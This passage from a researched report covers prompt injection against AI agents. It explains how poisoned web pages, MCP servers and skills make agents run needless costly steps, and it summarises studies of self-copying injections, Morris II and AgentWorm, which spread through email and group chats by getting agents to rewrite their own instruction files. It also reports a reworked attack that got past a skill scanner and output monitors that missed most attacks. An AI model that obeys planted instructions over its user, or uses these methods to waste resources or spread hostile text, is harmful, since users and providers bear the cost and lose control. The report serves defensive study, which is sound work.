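# Prompt injection that spreads through AI agents' tools, and its cost to AI service providers

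## What is the risk, and who pays when an agent uses more tokens?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action and reads the result until it has finished a task. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, through web pages, emails, shared documents and the output of other companies' software. Prompt injection means planting instructions in such text so that the agent follows them. Most public worry about it concerns theft, such as an agent sending someone's bank statements to a stranger. Planted instructions can also make an agent do far more work than its user asked for. Each extra step costs money, and under many subscriptions the user does not pay for it. If one piece of planted text reached many customers in the same week, the company selling the subscription would have to pay for all of the extra work at once.

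### One task, from request to answer

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a two-bedroom apartment near a certain station. The software around the model first puts together a prompt, the whole text the model will read. It contains standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the tools the agent may use, and the user's request. *How OpenAI Codex Works*, ByteByteGo's walk-through of OpenAI's coding agent, points out that the prompt is already long when the user starts typing.

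The model reads the prompt and responds with a tool call, which here is a request to run a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the end of the prompt. The model reads the longer prompt and makes another tool call to open the first listing, and the software adds that text too. After a dozen rounds, the model writes its recommendation and the loop stops. The design doesn't fix the number of rounds, though. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, possibly enough to fill its context window (the most text the model can handle at once, including what it writes).

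Providers measure usage in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and Zed, which makes a code editor and resells access to AI models, puts it at roughly three to four characters of English. Providers usually charge separate rates for input tokens, output tokens, and cached input, which is text that the model processed in an earlier round and the provider can reuse cheaply.

Long tasks are expensive because the model rereads the earlier text in every round. If the opening prompt has 10,000 tokens and each tool result adds 2,000, the model reads 190,000 tokens in total over 10 rounds and 1.96 million over 40, about ten times as many for four times the rounds. Caching removes much of the added cost. On OpenAI's November 2026 rate card for business customers, GPT-6.2 Sol costs 50 credits per million input tokens and only 2.5 per million cached ones. If everything but the newest text is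 billed at the cached rate, input costs about 1.8 credits for the short task and 9.1 for the long one, or five times as much. Output costs an additional 250 credits per million tokens. The token counts in this example are made up, but cost generally grows faster than the number of rounds, and caching slows that growth without stopping it.

Now suppose that one of the apartment listings contains a hidden paragraph addressed to any AI that reads it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an example in which such a paragraph gets the agent to recommend that listing regardless of what the user wanted. In an indirect prompt injection like this one, an agent follows instructions that are hidden in content it reads and that its user never gave.

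The attack works because the listing and the user's request both reach the model as text in one prompt. Labels in the prompt can mark who wrote which part, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this learned behaviour can fail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. For this reason, the NCSC's expert warned that the weakness may never go away entirely and advised defenders to limit the damage, according to Infosecurity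 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI trains its models to resist injections and runs automated monitors to block them, but still called resistance "a hard, open problem".

### Cost, reach and copying

A web page is the simplest place to hide an instruction, but agents also take in text through two newer routes, MCP servers and skills. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which run on MCP servers. An agent that uses an MCP server reads whatever the server returns. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with some code, that teaches an agent how to do a kind of task, such as filing expenses. People share both through public registries, which are like phone app stores but with less checking. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, warns in its catalogue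 of attacks on AI that these registries may be largely unregulated, and that a poisoned tool can mix malicious instructions with genuine results so that it seems to work normally.

An exploit delivered by any of these routes can do three separate things. It can raise the cost of a task by pushing the agent into needless searches or into work that it keeps handing back to itself. It can reach many users. It can also copy itself if the agent writes the hostile text somewhere other agents will read it, such as an outgoing email or a shared document. An exploit that can copy itself is called a self-replicating prompt injection.

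An injection's cost, its reach and its ability to copy itself are separate properties, though people tend to group them under the word "worm". An injection could triple one company's bill without affecting anyone else, while one that spreads from inbox to inbox stealing addresses may add almost nothing to token use. The cost shock that would trouble a provider requires both high cost and wide reach, but the injection doesn't have to copy itself. A bad update to a popular skill would reach everyone who installs it, and a busy web page would reach every agent that visits it. Researchers have built self-copying injections in experiments, and these deserve attention because copying can give wide reach to an attacker who starts with very little. But someone looking only for AI worms would miss attacks through skill updates and web pages.

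To spread widely, an attack also needs the same text to work on many agents. This is easier for the attacker because, as MITRE observes, many systems rely on the same few models and so share the same vulnerabilities.

Two public classifications already cover attacks that run up the victim's costs. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue added an entry for them on 30 March 2026. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes an adversary coercing an agent into computationally expensive tool calls "that waste resources and consume API budgets" (an API is the connection through which software buys model use). The entry lists prompt injection and poisoned tool data as ways to do this. It belongs to a wider category, *Cost Harvesting*, which MITRE distinguishes from hijacking computers for one's own purposes because the attacker gets no useful computing and only wants the victim to lose money. A thief has an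 obvious reason to steal credentials, but someone who sets out to waste a stranger's tokens needs a grudge, a competitor's motive or a taste for vandalism. The cost could also be a side effect of an exploit written for something else.

MITRE grades its entries by maturity. In the July 2026 data, it grades this one "Feasible", flooding an AI service with requests "Demonstrated", and publishing poisoned agent tools "Realized". So it rates publishing poisoned tools as more mature than the cost attack those tools could deliver.

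The other classification comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security whose top-ten lists many companies use as checklists. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. It includes denial of wallet, in which the attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays by use. The attacker it describes is mostly a person sending queries directly. If an agent instead picks up a hostile instruction while it works, the requests come from a legitimate customer, and a limit aimed at suspicious accounts would catch few of them.

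The August 2026 edition is more relevant to agents. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing and the victim spends a lot. Tool chains connected through MCP are among the things that multiply the cost of a single input. The ranks are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs, because a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest. Prompt injection stayed first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. The list's editors attribute this to good defences. They may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not seen significant use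 of the technique by attackers.

Both MITRE's entry and OWASP's 2025 text describe one victim at a time. To understand what happens with thousands of victims, we first need to know who pays for an agent's tokens.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Here, "provider" means any company that sells the use of AI, whether it runs the model itself or buys tokens from a company that does. Four arrangements cover most of the market.

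Under a flat rate with no cap, the provider pays for all extra use. Such plans have become scarce for agents, but some plans still include flat-rate features. OpenAI's business rate card still lists chat with its quick "Instant" option as unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse, and charges a fixed 30 credits for a message in agent mode. If a hostile page turned a ten-step errand into a two-hundred-step one, OpenAI would still charge the customer 30 credits under its rate card and would pay for the extra steps itself. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar pricing system until June 2026. When GitHub (2026) announced the end of that system, it explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that the company had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost".

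Consumer plans now usually charge a flat rate and cap usage. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 a month for five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan, with five-hour and weekly limits. An exploit can cost Anthropic much more than a subscriber's normal use, but no more than the full allowance. If a subscriber typically uses a fifth of the allowance, an attack can use the other four-fifths. Once the allowance runs out, the subscriber can't use the product until the limit resets.

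Subscribers can also pay to continue past their plan's limit. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* says that customers who opt in are charged the ordinary per-token price for further work, until they reach a monthly spending limit or run out of prepaid balance. They can also set the spending limit to "unlimited" and have the balance refill automatically. If a customer did both, Anthropic would bear the cost of a runaway agent's tokens up to the plan's limit, and the customer would pay for all the tokens after that, with no cap.

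On a metered plan the customer pays for every token. OpenAI bills businesses on credits this way for its Codex and ChatGPT Work agents, and large organisations on flexible pricing have no fixed rate limits there. Copilot now also bills by usage, and its $10 plan includes $10 of credits, which tokens use up. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* describes a single pool of credits shared by everyone in a company, so heavy users can draw on what light users leave. One misled agent could therefore drain credits that colleagues were counting on. What happens after that depends on whether the administrator has allowed further spending. An exploit among metered customers brings the provider revenue, though customers may ask for their money back once they see the bill.

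The last arrangement is resale. Zed pays other companies for the large models it offers and, according to its *Plans & Pricing*, charges users the developer's list price plus 10%. The $10 Pro plan includes $5 of token credit, and a default limit stops use after another $10. Zed therefore stands to lose little from wasted tokens. A reseller that charged a flat price with no cap would be in the worst position of anyone here, because it would owe the model developer the agreed price for every wasted token. A developer running its own model presumably produces a token for less than it charges, so the same waste costs it less.

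In a hypothetical case, a customer's normal use costs $60 a month to serve, and an exploit would raise that to $400 if nothing stopped it. If the plan has a cap, it takes effect at $150. For simplicity, a token in this example costs the same to produce as to buy.

| Arrangement | Extra cost to the seller | Extra cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate, no cap | $340 | None |
| Flat rate with a cap | $90 | No money, but no service until the limit resets |
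| Flat rate with a cap, then unlimited paid credits | $90 | $250 |
| Metered | None | $340 |
| Resold at a flat rate, no cap | $340, owed to the model developer | None |
| Resold at list price plus 10%, no spending limit | None (the reseller earns $34) | $374 |

A provider that bears such costs has to build them into its price, which requires the two quantities insurers use, frequency (how often a costly event happens) and severity (how much each one costs). If 2 customers in 100 have a runaway agent in a given month and each incident costs the provider $50, the average cost is $1 per customer per month. A $100 subscription easily covers that, as long as the incidents are independent and the rate doesn't suddenly rise from 2 in 100 to 60 in 100.

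## How much can an injection raise the cost of one task?

The $50 figure in that example was invented. Researchers have measured how much attacks raise the cost of a task, and their average results range from about 1.5 to 658 times the normal cost. Each is a version of the task multiplier, which is the cost of a task under attack divided by its normal cost. If a task that usually costs 20 cents ends up costing a dollar, the multiplier is 5. The results vary so widely mainly because the research teams counted different things and started from very different normal costs.

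### Why ten times the turns cost more than ten times as much

Call each round of the agent's loop a turn. Suppose the opening prompt has *c* tokens and every turn adds *a* tokens of tool calls and results. The model reads *c* tokens on turn 1, *c* + *a* on turn 2, *c* + 2*a* on turn 3, and so on. Over *n* turns, the total input is

*nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

The *nc* part is the opening prompt, which the model reads *n* times. The rest is the history. The model rereads turn 1's additions on all *n* − 1 later turns, turn 2's on *n* − 2 turns, and so on down to zero for the last turn.

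An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 1,000 tokens per turn reads 60,000 tokens over 5 turns, of which 10,000 are history from earlier turns. Over 50 turns it reads 1,725,000 tokens, of which 1,225,000 are history. The number of turns rises tenfold, but the input rises almost 29-fold. Beyond 21 turns, history makes up more than half of the total input. Well beyond that point, doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input.

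This is why needless steps raise the cost more than long tool results do. Doubling *a* can at most double the input, while doubling *n* can come close to quadrupling it. Output grows only in proportion to the number of turns, but it costs more per token than input. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, for instance, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Persistent Billable State* and also ran a small check of the rereading. They had an agent search a three-page document, which took four model calls. When they padded only the first search result, each of the three later calls grew by about 404 tokens. When they padded every result, the later calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens. The agent found the right answer every time. Only six of the eight runs gave usable token counts, but the pattern matches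 the formula's prediction.

Zhang and colleagues compared keeping an agent's full history with deleting or compressing old tool results. On tasks where the agent could manage without the old results, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more. On tasks where it needed them, deletion led to only 2 successes out of 12 with each of the two providers tested, while compression led to 10 out of 12 with one and 11 out of 12 with the other. Agents usually need at least some of their history, so a long task normally includes the cost of rereading some of it.

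The cost of each turn can get high, but it can't grow indefinitely, because a model can read only what fits in its context window. When the history gets too long, many agents replace it with a summary and carry on.

### How caching lowers the bill

The discount for cached text can apply to most of a long prompt. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache can cover the whole front part of the prompt, including tool descriptions, standing instructions and earlier messages. Reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price to store it for five minutes, or twice the normal price to store it for an hour.

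In the example above, the 5-turn task writes 14,000 tokens to the cache and rereads 46,000. At the five-minute rate, that costs as much as 22,100 ordinary input tokens. The 50-turn task writes 59,000 and rereads 1,666,000, which costs as much as about 240,000 ordinary input tokens. Caching cuts the 50-turn task's input cost by 86%. Without caching, its input would cost 29 times as much as the 5-turn task's. With caching, it costs about 11 times as much, which is close to the tenfold difference in turns.

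The cost still includes a term that grows with the square of the number of turns, but at a tenth of the price. If the same agent ran for 500 turns and its context window were large enough, its input would cost the same as 13.6 million ordinary tokens, or 56 times the input cost of 50 turns.

The discount also depends on timing. Anthropic starts counting the five minutes when a request begins, so if a response takes four minutes, the next request must start within about one minute to get the discount. An agent that waits too long for a slow test has to pay to write its history into the cache again.

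### From needless thinking to needless steps

Early work on this kind of attack targeted a single model call. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked reasoning models, which write out their working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Text planted in material that the model would look up made it do a lot of needless reasoning, though the model usually still answered the user's question as well as before. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, with OpenAI's o1.

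How much an attack multiplies token use depends heavily on how many tokens the task normally needs. Across five sets of questions, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on average under attack, and between 160 and 1,300 without it. The attack therefore multiplied token use by 6 to 46, although it added about the same number of tokens on every set.

Kumar and colleagues later tried the attack on three coding agents, where reasoning tokens rose by between 1.1 and 12.7 times.

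Providers limit the length of each response, which caps the cost of a single model call. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026, revised March 2026) describes an attack that gets around this cap by working through a tool. The malicious MCP servers returned the correct result, but only after taking the agent through a series of needless steps. Each step was still subject to the response limit, but the costs of the steps added up.

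The experiment tested six models on tasks from two standard collections, ToolBench and BFCL, with 464 requests in all. Each request needed only one tool. The agent was a simulator with canned tool results, so it didn't touch real services. In the most extreme case, average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per request, the 658-fold increase that other papers now cite.

The smallest increase was 66-fold, for the model Seed-32B on ToolBench. Its output rose from 1,298 tokens to 85,037, so this attack wasted more tokens than the 658-fold one, which raised output from 87 tokens to 57,255. All twelve combinations of model and task collection ended up between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. The multipliers differed mainly because the starting points did, and 87 tokens is very low. At Claude Haiku 4.5's price, 57,255 output tokens cost about 29 cents. The rereading would add to that, but the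 658-fold figure counts only output.

The attack also did some harm to the tasks themselves. Between 76% and 96% of attacked requests produced both the intended waste and a correct answer, compared with success rates of 84% to 100% without the attack. The gap between the two figures ranged from almost nothing for some models to almost 20 percentage points for others.

### Costs that tokens don't show

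If a provider runs its own models, an injection also uses up its electricity and computing capacity. Zhou and colleagues measured both on a server with eight high-end AI chips. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and for one model on ToolBench it rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.

Memory is probably the more serious constraint. While a model works on a request, the chips store the processed text in a part of memory called the key-value cache. Normal requests used less than 1% of this memory at their peak, while attacked requests used 35% to 74%, leaving much less room for other users' requests.

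To measure the effect on other users, the researchers ran ordinary work on the same server at the same time. The speed of that work fell by about half on average, and in one of the worst cases it fell from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. A large provider can spread its load over many machines, so a few attacked tasks wouldn't halve anyone's speed. If a large fraction of tasks were attacked at once, though, the provider would have to add machines or let everyone wait, and a count of the attacker's tokens includes neither that expense nor that delay.

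The output monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried caught less than 3% of the attacks. One method asked the model whether its own behaviour looked suspicious. The other two used separate models, built to detect unsafe content, to check the whole record of the task. All three often flagged attacks in the style of *OverThink*, but they check for content that seems harmful or off-task, and here there was only a tool that seemed to need a lot of steps. Safety filters are therefore unsuited to detecting this attack, though it is easy to notice from the token count, which is hundreds of times higher than usual. Limits on tokens and tool calls did bound the cost in the same experiments.

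### What happens in working agents

The multipliers are much lower in agents that people actually use. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tested a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on whichever model its owner chooses. They installed the skill in the usual way and connected the agent to three commercial models with real billing. In the current version of the paper, the median input was 2.74 to 16.40 times normal, and cost at list prices was 2.75 to 14.79 times normal.

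Part of the reason is that a working agent is already expensive to run, even without an attack. OpenClaw sends the model its standing instructions, tool descriptions and installed skills on every turn. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary request already used about 60,600 input tokens. If the 658-fold attack had added its roughly 57,000 output tokens to that request, with output priced at five times input, the cost would have risen only about 5.6 times, not counting any rereading.

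The same effect explains the differences between models within the experiment. In the worst case, the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro read about 205,000 extra tokens. In the costliest case that still gave the right answer, the agent running on Claude read about 196,000 extra. The amounts are similar, but the multiplier was 16.4 for Gemini and 4.2 for Claude because Gemini's ordinary request used only 13,300 tokens.

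Some OpenClaw agents also took a shortcut by writing and running a script to do the needless work. A simulated agent that can only call one tool has to write that work out token by token. Gemini began by following the steps directly and then switched to a script, so its output never went above about 1,300 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash used a script early on, and its input stayed near 150,000 tokens even when Dong and Lu made the attack much more demanding. The scripts removed most of the extra writing but not the extra turns, and the model still had to process its history again on each turn.

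Caching lowers the cost of an attacked task much more than it lowers the multiplier over a normal task. In the most demanding test with Claude, 295,000 of the 310,000 input tokens were cached. Dong and Lu charged all of them at the full rate, so the attacked task cost $1.01 and a normal one 19 cents. If cached tokens were charged at a tenth of that rate, ignoring the surcharge for writing to the cache, the attacked task would cost about 21 cents and the normal one about 5. The attacked task's bill falls by nearly four-fifths, but the multiplier only falls from 5.4 to about 4.5, because the discount applies to normal tasks too.

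That test also failed from the user's point of view. The conversation outgrew the context window, the software compressed it, and the agent never returned the expected result. Someone still has to pay for a failed task, but the user would be more likely to notice it than a successful one, and might well try again.

The comparison takes its "normal" figure from typical requests rather than from a step-by-step repeat of the same work without the attack. The ratios are therefore a reasonable guide to how far an attacked task departs from everyday use, but a less reliable measure of the malicious skill's own effect.

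Two other studies of malicious skills point to a similar range or lower. *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) used 50 real skills with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran on models from another company, Z.ai. Depending on the model, the median multiplier was between 4.0 and 6.1 and the average between 5.4 and 10.1. The largest was 75.9. In one case, the cost of sorting the entries of a meditation log into four categories rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The agent still completed the task, but it ran 28 commands instead of 3.

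These numbers are high partly because Zheng and Chen tried about twenty versions of each skill and kept the most expensive. An attacker could do the same, but one who took less care would raise the cost less. The average also gives a cheap task as much weight as an expensive one. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the average token multiplier was 6.0, but the total cost of the tasks rose from $133 to $464, a factor of 3.5. The second figure is more useful to a provider, which pays the total.

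The malicious skills mostly didn't need the exact files they were designed around. The ten skills tested on new documents or code of the same kind kept 92% of their original multiplier on average. This suggests that one skill could raise costs for many people with different work, although the test covered only one model.

At the low end, *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill that sent OpenClaw agents on a short detour through harmless skills. Completion rates changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points across 491 tasks and six models. Token use rose by 50% to 81% on single tasks, and cached tokens rose by 26% to 92%. These increases cover only tasks where the agent chose the malicious skill and finished the job both with and without it. When experienced OpenClaw users wrote 30 new tasks, the agent chose the skill in only 10.

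An increase of 50% is far smaller than one of 658-fold, but it could still do harm because a user would have little reason to notice it and a provider might mistake it for normal growth in use.

### When the agent doesn't stop

Large multipliers also appear outside simulators with tiny tasks. The main evidence is from *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which added 14 malicious tools to the 44 normal ones in Qwen Code, a working coding assistant. The tools led the agent into repeated, needless steps. Average token use (input plus output) rose by between 5.5 and 142.4 times across five models.

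The tasks used many tokens even without an attack. With the model GLM-4.6, a programming problem normally took 334,000 tokens, and 33.8 million under attack. If nearly all of those were input tokens at $1 per million, the cost would rise from about 33 cents to $34. If every token were billed at the cached rate, it would rise from about 3 cents to $3.40.

This seems to be because many of these runs had no natural end. In *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain*, the attack was designed to let the task finish with the right answer. In the coding assistant, some agents kept going until they ran out of budget and produced nothing. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 turns per session. When an agent would otherwise run forever, the multiplier depends mostly on the experimenters' limit, so a product with a lower limit would have a lower multiplier.

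The simpler agent, which worked on mathematics, science and short programming questions, used up to 14.59 times the normal number of tokens in the main tests and up to 15.37 times in a further test with a setting meant to cut needless reasoning. Its answers often got worse, too. On the programming questions, three of the six models fell from 30–41% correct to below 10%. On the science questions, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy while using several times more tokens, so this kind of attack can be much harder to notice from the answers in some kinds of work than in others.

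The larger figures warrant caution. The coding assistant's results come from only seven problems, though the researchers ran each five times. They also tested only openly available models that they ran themselves, partly because attacking a commercial service might break its rules. Nobody has shown a 100-fold increase in an agent such as Claude Code or Codex.

### Which multiplier to use

Zhang and colleagues report an even larger number, a maximum of 14,293, in *Persistent Billable State*. It is the total input in a session divided by the input of the first call, not a task multiplier, so even a normal task scores high if it runs for a while. The 5-turn task from the start of this section would score 6, and the 50-turn task would score 172.5.

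When the same researchers compared tasks of exactly four turns, attacked tasks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal ones, so an attack that can't add turns adds little cost. In sessions without a fixed number of turns, the median attacked session cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. There were only nine normal sessions, and they were on a different task, so the dollar amounts are more useful than their ratio.

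| Study | Agent | What it counts | Times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulator, one tool per task | Output tokens | 66 to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen Code, openly available models | Input and output tokens | 5.5 to 142.4 |
| Dong and Lu | OpenClaw, commercial models | Input tokens | 2.74 to 16.40 |
| Zheng and Chen | Claude Code and Codex | Input and output tokens, most expensive version | 4.0 to 6.1 (medians) |
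| Liu and colleagues | OpenClaw with stand-ins for some outside services | Total tokens | 1.5 to 1.8 |

In most of this evidence, an injection multiplies the cost of a task by roughly 1.5 to 16 when the agent still completes it, with occasional tasks well above that range. A 100-fold increase is possible if the agent gets stuck in a loop and nothing stops it.

It is unclear whether better models bring these numbers down. Zheng and Chen found that the stronger model in each of two pairs had the lower multiplier, for example 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 10.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite with needless thinking, where Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, from early 2025. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a stronger model might be better at recognising a pointless step and also more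 willing to think hard about a pointless problem.

A provider setting prices needs to know the extra cost in dollars more than the ratio. In the *Clawdrain* tests, an attacked task that succeeded cost between 1 and 61 cents more than a normal one at full list prices. The meditation log cost $5.20 more, and the runaway programming problem might have cost about $3 to $34 more. None of these would matter much to a provider if they happened once a month. The increase in a customer's whole bill depends on how many of their tasks run into the exploit.

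## How do injections pass from one agent to another in experiments?

A customer's agent can pick up an exploit from another agent, without visiting a hostile page or installing a bad skill. Suppose a hostile email reaches Ana's assistant, which copies the text into a reply to Ben. Ben's assistant reads the same text when it next goes through his inbox, and may copy it into an email to someone else. The attacker sent only the first email, and neither Ana nor Ben chose to pass anything on.

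An injection spreads when an agent reads hostile text, follows it, and writes it where another agent will read it. If any step fails, the copying stops. An agent that follows the text but can't send messages or save files can't pass it on, and text copied into a document that no other agent opens spreads no further.

### Why some outbreaks die out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with its reproduction number, which also works for agents. For agents, it is the average number of others that each infected agent infects before someone cleans up that agent or the injected text stops working. An agent is infected if it has followed the text and will pass it on.

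Suppose each infected assistant sends the text to five others, and 10% of those follow it and pass it on. The reproduction number is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If 100 assistants start out infected, they infect 50 more, those infect 25, and the outbreak ends after about 200 infections in total. If 30% follow the text instead, the reproduction number is 1.5. The same 100 assistants then infect 150, those infect 225, and the tenth round adds about 5,800. Growth slows only when there are fewer agents left that haven't received the text.

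When the reproduction number *R* is below one, the expected total number of infected agents is the starting number divided by 1 − *R*. If an injection with a reproduction number of 0.9 first infected 1,000 agents through a popular web page, it would infect about 10,000 in total. Copying can therefore matter to a provider even when an injection that started in a single agent would infect few others.

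The number is an average, so luck matters while few agents are infected. If each infected agent contacts five others and has a 30% chance of infecting each one, an outbreak that starts from one agent dies out by itself about a third of the time, while one that starts from 100 agents almost never does.

The reproduction number also doesn't measure how long each round takes, which could be two minutes in a busy group chat or a week between people who rarely email each other.

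### From email assistants to group chats

Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit presented an early demonstration, Morris II, in March 2024. Elgan explains in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that they named it after the Morris worm, a program that caused havoc on the internet in 1988.

One version targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up relevant old messages in a database before writing an answer. The hostile email was stored in that database. When the assistant later retrieved it, the text got the model to put private data into a reply, and the reply carried the hostile text into the recipient's database. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes this account from Nassi, one of the researchers. A second version hid the instruction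 in an image and got the assistant to forward the message.

TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* reports that Morris II, a worm built to steal data, extracted social security numbers and credit card details in tests, and that the researchers sent their paper to Google and OpenAI as a warning. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* reports that they worked entirely in a laboratory. The assistants they tested were much simpler than today's agents.

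Two years later, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on a product that people use: OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the *Clawdrain* tests. (This is not the Zhang team behind *Persistent Billable State*.) The paper first appeared in March 2026, when the researchers called the attack ClawWorm. People often connect OpenClaw to group chats that include other people's agents. The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated machine and simulated the chats between them.

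An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files. The software loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them. The attack got agents to save the hostile text there, so a single successful message could control an agent's behaviour from then on. The text arrived through a web page, a skill from the public registry, or a direct message from an infected agent.

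A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text, carried out its harmful instruction after a restart, and sent the text on during a later, ordinary conversation. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. Attacks succeeded in 82% of trials through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. Success rates also varied by model, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

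A good part of this success came from letting the infected agent try again after the victim refused. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% for Kimi to 62% for MiniMax. The rates with retries may be more realistic for an agent that shares a channel with an infected one for weeks, since it would face many attempts. The first-attempt rates are a better guide for a brief encounter between two strangers' agents.

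The main trials checked whether the victim sent the text on, but not whether the next agent accepted it. To test that, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five steps, in which each infected agent met a new one. The chains averaged 4.8 steps by the skill route, 4.1 by the web route and 3.0 by direct message. The paper's default model, MiniMax, was the most susceptible of the five, so chains among other models would probably be shorter.

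Direct messages were the least effective route because each agent rewrote the text, and after a few rounds the wording had become vaguer and less commanding. On the other two routes, agents passed on only a link or the name of a skill, so the text behind it stayed the same. That makes those routes more durable, but it also gives defenders a single page or skill to take down. Agents that had already saved the text would still have it, but the link or skill name they passed on would no longer work.

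The researchers found the same weakness outside OpenClaw, in Hermes Agent, a Nous Research assistant that scans new skills for dangerous content. The scanner blocked the original attack every time, but a reworked version got past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

### How far to trust the projected reproduction number

Zhang and colleagues use these success rates to estimate reproduction numbers from 2.0 for Kimi to 4.2 for MiniMax. They multiplied each model's success rate by five, the number of other agents they assume an agent meets in one "interaction cycle". They call five conservative but didn't measure it. If agents met only one other agent per cycle, the same calculation would give 0.40 to 0.84.

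The outbreak could continue even with those lower numbers, because they cover only one cycle and an infected agent stays infected. In another 90 trials, the saved text survived five restarts every time, and no agent removed it. The projection assumes that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. Over that period, the paper's formula gives a reproduction number of 21 to 32 with five contacts per cycle.

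The table below shows how much an outbreak's growth depends on the assumptions. Early in an outbreak, each infected agent at the start of a cycle becomes (1 + contacts × success rate) × (1 − share cleaned up) infected agents by the end. A result below 1 means the outbreak is shrinking. The 63% columns use the average success rate from the experiment, and the 10% columns use a made-up rate for a setting much less favourable to spread.

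| New contacts per cycle | 63% success, 5% cleaned up | 63% success, 50% cleaned up | 10% success, 5% cleaned up | 10% success, 50% cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.08 | 1.43 | 0.75 |

When hardly any owners clean up their infected agents, the outbreak grows in every row, even at 10% success, because each infected agent has so many chances to infect others. Fast cleanup stops the outbreak in all the cases with 10% success but in only one of those with 63% success. With five contacts and 63% success, owners would have to clean up about 76% of infected agents every cycle for the outbreak to shrink.

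The projection also treats all 40,000 active OpenClaw agents as one evenly connected network. But some agents are in large public channels while others talk only to their owner, and owners choose different models and settings. Zhang and colleagues expect injections to spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the laboratory, because ordinary chat would make the hostile messages less prominent, people might notice a strange request and step in, and some platforms would shorten or filter the text.

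Their estimate is too low in one respect, because it counts only agents that both carried out the harmful instruction and passed the text on. An agent can pass the text on without carrying out the instruction. Kimi, for example, met all three conditions in 40% of trials but passed the text on in 55%. With five contacts, using the higher rate would raise Kimi's estimate from 2.0 to 2.75 per cycle.

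The researchers also tested OpenClaw's own security settings. Restricting which commands an agent may run stopped agents from carrying out the harmful instruction in every trial, but 70% still passed the text on, compared with 76% without the restriction. An owner who watched only for damage or an unusual bill would not notice these silent carriers. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards file changes afterwards, stopped the infection completely because the agent could no longer save the text permanently.

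Few people seem to use either setting. Of 50 real configuration files that OpenClaw users had published on GitHub, none turned on the sandbox or restricted commands. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, but a sandbox that users have to switch on themselves won't protect all of them.

Written warnings helped less. The strongest one, which told agents not to change their own instruction files at a stranger's request, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. In many of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent read both the warning and the hostile text in the same file and gave them equal weight.

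### When agents persuade each other

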